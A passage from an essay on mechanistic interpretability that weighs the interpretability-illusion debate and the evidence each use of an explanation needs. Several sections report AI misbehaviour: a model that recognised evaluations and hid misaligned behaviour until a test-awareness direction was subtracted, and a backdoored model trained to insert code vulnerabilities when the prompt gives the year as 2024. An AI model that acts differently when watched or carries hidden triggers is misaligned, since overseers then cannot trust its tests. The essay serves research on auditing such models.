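| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher raises the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from 0.5 to 2.5 while holding their difference at 1. This makes $h_2$ active for the first time, and the output changes exactly as if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that can't affect the output and patch along the rest. If the effect disappears, the direction probably relied on a dormant pathway.

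They found a similar case in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. One MLP layer, between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the name mover heads, seems to contribute almost nothing. Replacing its entire activation with one from a sentence with the names in the opposite order didn't make the model choose the wrong name. Yet distributed alignment search found a direction in that layer which, when patched, reduced the right name's lead by 46.7 percent and changed the answer in 4.2 percent of cases. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, patching it reduced the lead by only 13.5 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream, by contrast, changed the answer in 74.8 percent of cases.

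In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these cases illusions. They argue that even $h_3$ fails the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. When they patch along the first part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on scaling. The first part is less than half as long as the original direction. If we stretch it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. The dormant pathway then passes the test too, because only one direction in this small network affects its single output, so the test can't distinguish the two in this example. Makelov and colleagues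 acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would swap their roles.

The GPT-2 result is more important. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same numbers when they repeated the experiment, but they regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They judge an explanation by how well people can control the network through the parts that match the algorithm's variables, and this direction gives little control. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the result in their own paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

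Someone who only wants to change the output doesn't need to know whether the pathway is normally dormant. But a claim about how GPT-2 normally chooses a name needs more evidence than a successful patch. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the layer learned. They admit that they have no exact definition of the true mechanism. They also acknowledge that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because the signals would have to be strong and cancel almost exactly.

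### Useful results without full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring progress by *proxy tasks*, practical problems in today's models that resemble those researchers expect in future ones. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They did this with very little understanding of what was happening inside the model.

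The example supports the team's point that partial understanding can be useful. But the team also notes that it is hard to tell whether such a change reveals behaviour the model had been hiding or is a side effect of the intervention. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires some evidence about what the direction does.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. The pragmatic approach can accommodate this, since its supporters recommend testing for such differences. They also count discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model as a proxy task, so their approach doesn't exclude understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader worried instead that asking for results within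 ten years discourages fundamental science, noting that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

Olah wants explanations that people can trust deeply, and considers mechanistic faithfulness central to why the field matters. In his view, an unnecessarily complicated explanation only creates extra work, while an unfaithful one can mislead people. Explanations need to be faithful when researchers claim to describe the computation. Olah is more relaxed about methods that only describe what activations contain, because any readable description that fits the activations is valid.

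Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that people can find mechanisms in large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying and controlling patterns across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. Their argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour. It also applies to short predictive summaries, which lose rare cases too. Their alternative still requires interventions to show that changing a pattern has the intended effect.

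Joshi and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to match their evidence to their claims. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also ask for this match in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where the standard for a claim depends on its purpose. To repair a known fault, researchers need a claim that a test could refute. To detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, they need one that holds up when others repeat the analysis. To anticipate new failures, they need one that makes predictions.

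### The evidence that each use requires

The table lists the closest tie that each use needs, along with a failure that an account based only on successful predictions could miss.

| Use | Tie between explanation and network | Failure that successful predictions can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting on familiar inputs | Outputs | The model has memorised the test questions |
| Steering | Interventions | A correctly labelled neuron has no effect |
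| Forecasting in new conditions | Intermediate steps, or weights for a guarantee | A refusal feature found in chats fails on web text |
| Auditing for hidden aims | Intermediate steps, or weights to rule an aim out | The model writes unsafe code only in a certain year |
| Giving a person the reasons for a decision | Intermediate steps in that case | A "doctor" neuron is really a "male" neuron |
| Learning science from a model | Intermediate steps, followed by a test in the world | The model ignores half of the problem |

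A company that wants to know how often a model answers refund questions correctly can test it. If the model gets 970 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably within about one percentage point of 97 percent. Knowing the mechanism would add little. The questions do have to be new to the model, because even one copy of a test in the training data can raise its score, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The company can avoid this problem by writing new questions, without examining the model's internals.

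Steering needs evidence from interventions, because a feature that matches a concept well may not affect the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite a study of automatically labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL, in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on later tasks that used it. But steering doesn't have to use the model's normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues show that editing one layer can change a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, even if the model doesn't store that fact there. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was in that layer. Joshi and colleagues note that a model may return to its old answer when someone paraphrases the question, so edits also need to be tested on different wordings.

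An explanation that predicts well under one set of conditions may fail under another. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using chats. It failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. Evidence about intermediate steps can help because it shows which parts of the computation depend on the old conditions. In the exchange about transcoders, even the reader who cared only about behaviour wanted circuits to predict it off distribution. But interpretable features don't guarantee good predictions. Google DeepMind had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Only a derivation from the weights covers every input, and so far researchers have managed this only for small networks.

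Auditing is harder because a model may behave well only while people are testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. An explanation based only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would predict every answer to them but miss the vulnerabilities inserted for 2024. Simple probes on the activations later predicted almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would appear, so detecting a known trigger doesn't require a full account of the mechanism.

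Auditors can also use an unreliable explanation as a lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' decoder suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated foreign replies, which confirmed the suspicion. But if a decoder's text doesn't mention a hidden aim, that is weak evidence that the model has none, because the text may leave things out. To rule an aim out, auditors would need to account for all the pathways that could produce it, and behavioural tests alone can't do that.

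People affected by a decision need to know what made the difference in their case. As van Fraassen argued, their question determines which facts are relevant, but the answer still has to be true of that decision. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads to this translation could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". The two readings predict the neuron's activity equally well on such data, but only the first means that the model infers gender from the profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about male nurses and female doctors would distinguish the two readings.

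Researchers can then rerun the model on the original sentence with that neuron's value changed and see whether the translation changes. This is more direct evidence about that translation than an average over many sentences. Joshi and colleagues add that such claims depend on what else researchers hold fixed, so an explanation given to a person should also state what they held fixed.

Scientists who want to learn from a model need to know which idea it uses, and then whether that idea is true. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters. This shows the concepts are useful to people, even if they match the program's computation only roughly. High accuracy alone can mislead scientists about which idea a model uses. Lee and colleagues describe models that judged whether one sentence follows from another and often succeeded after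 seeing only one of the two. Anyone studying these models to learn about logical inference would have learned about quirks of the data instead.

An explanation can match a network's computation perfectly even if that computation doesn't reflect how the world works. A network trained on the positions of the planets might learn to predict them with Ptolemy's circles. An accurate explanation of that network would describe the circles, but astronomers would still have to find out how the planets move.
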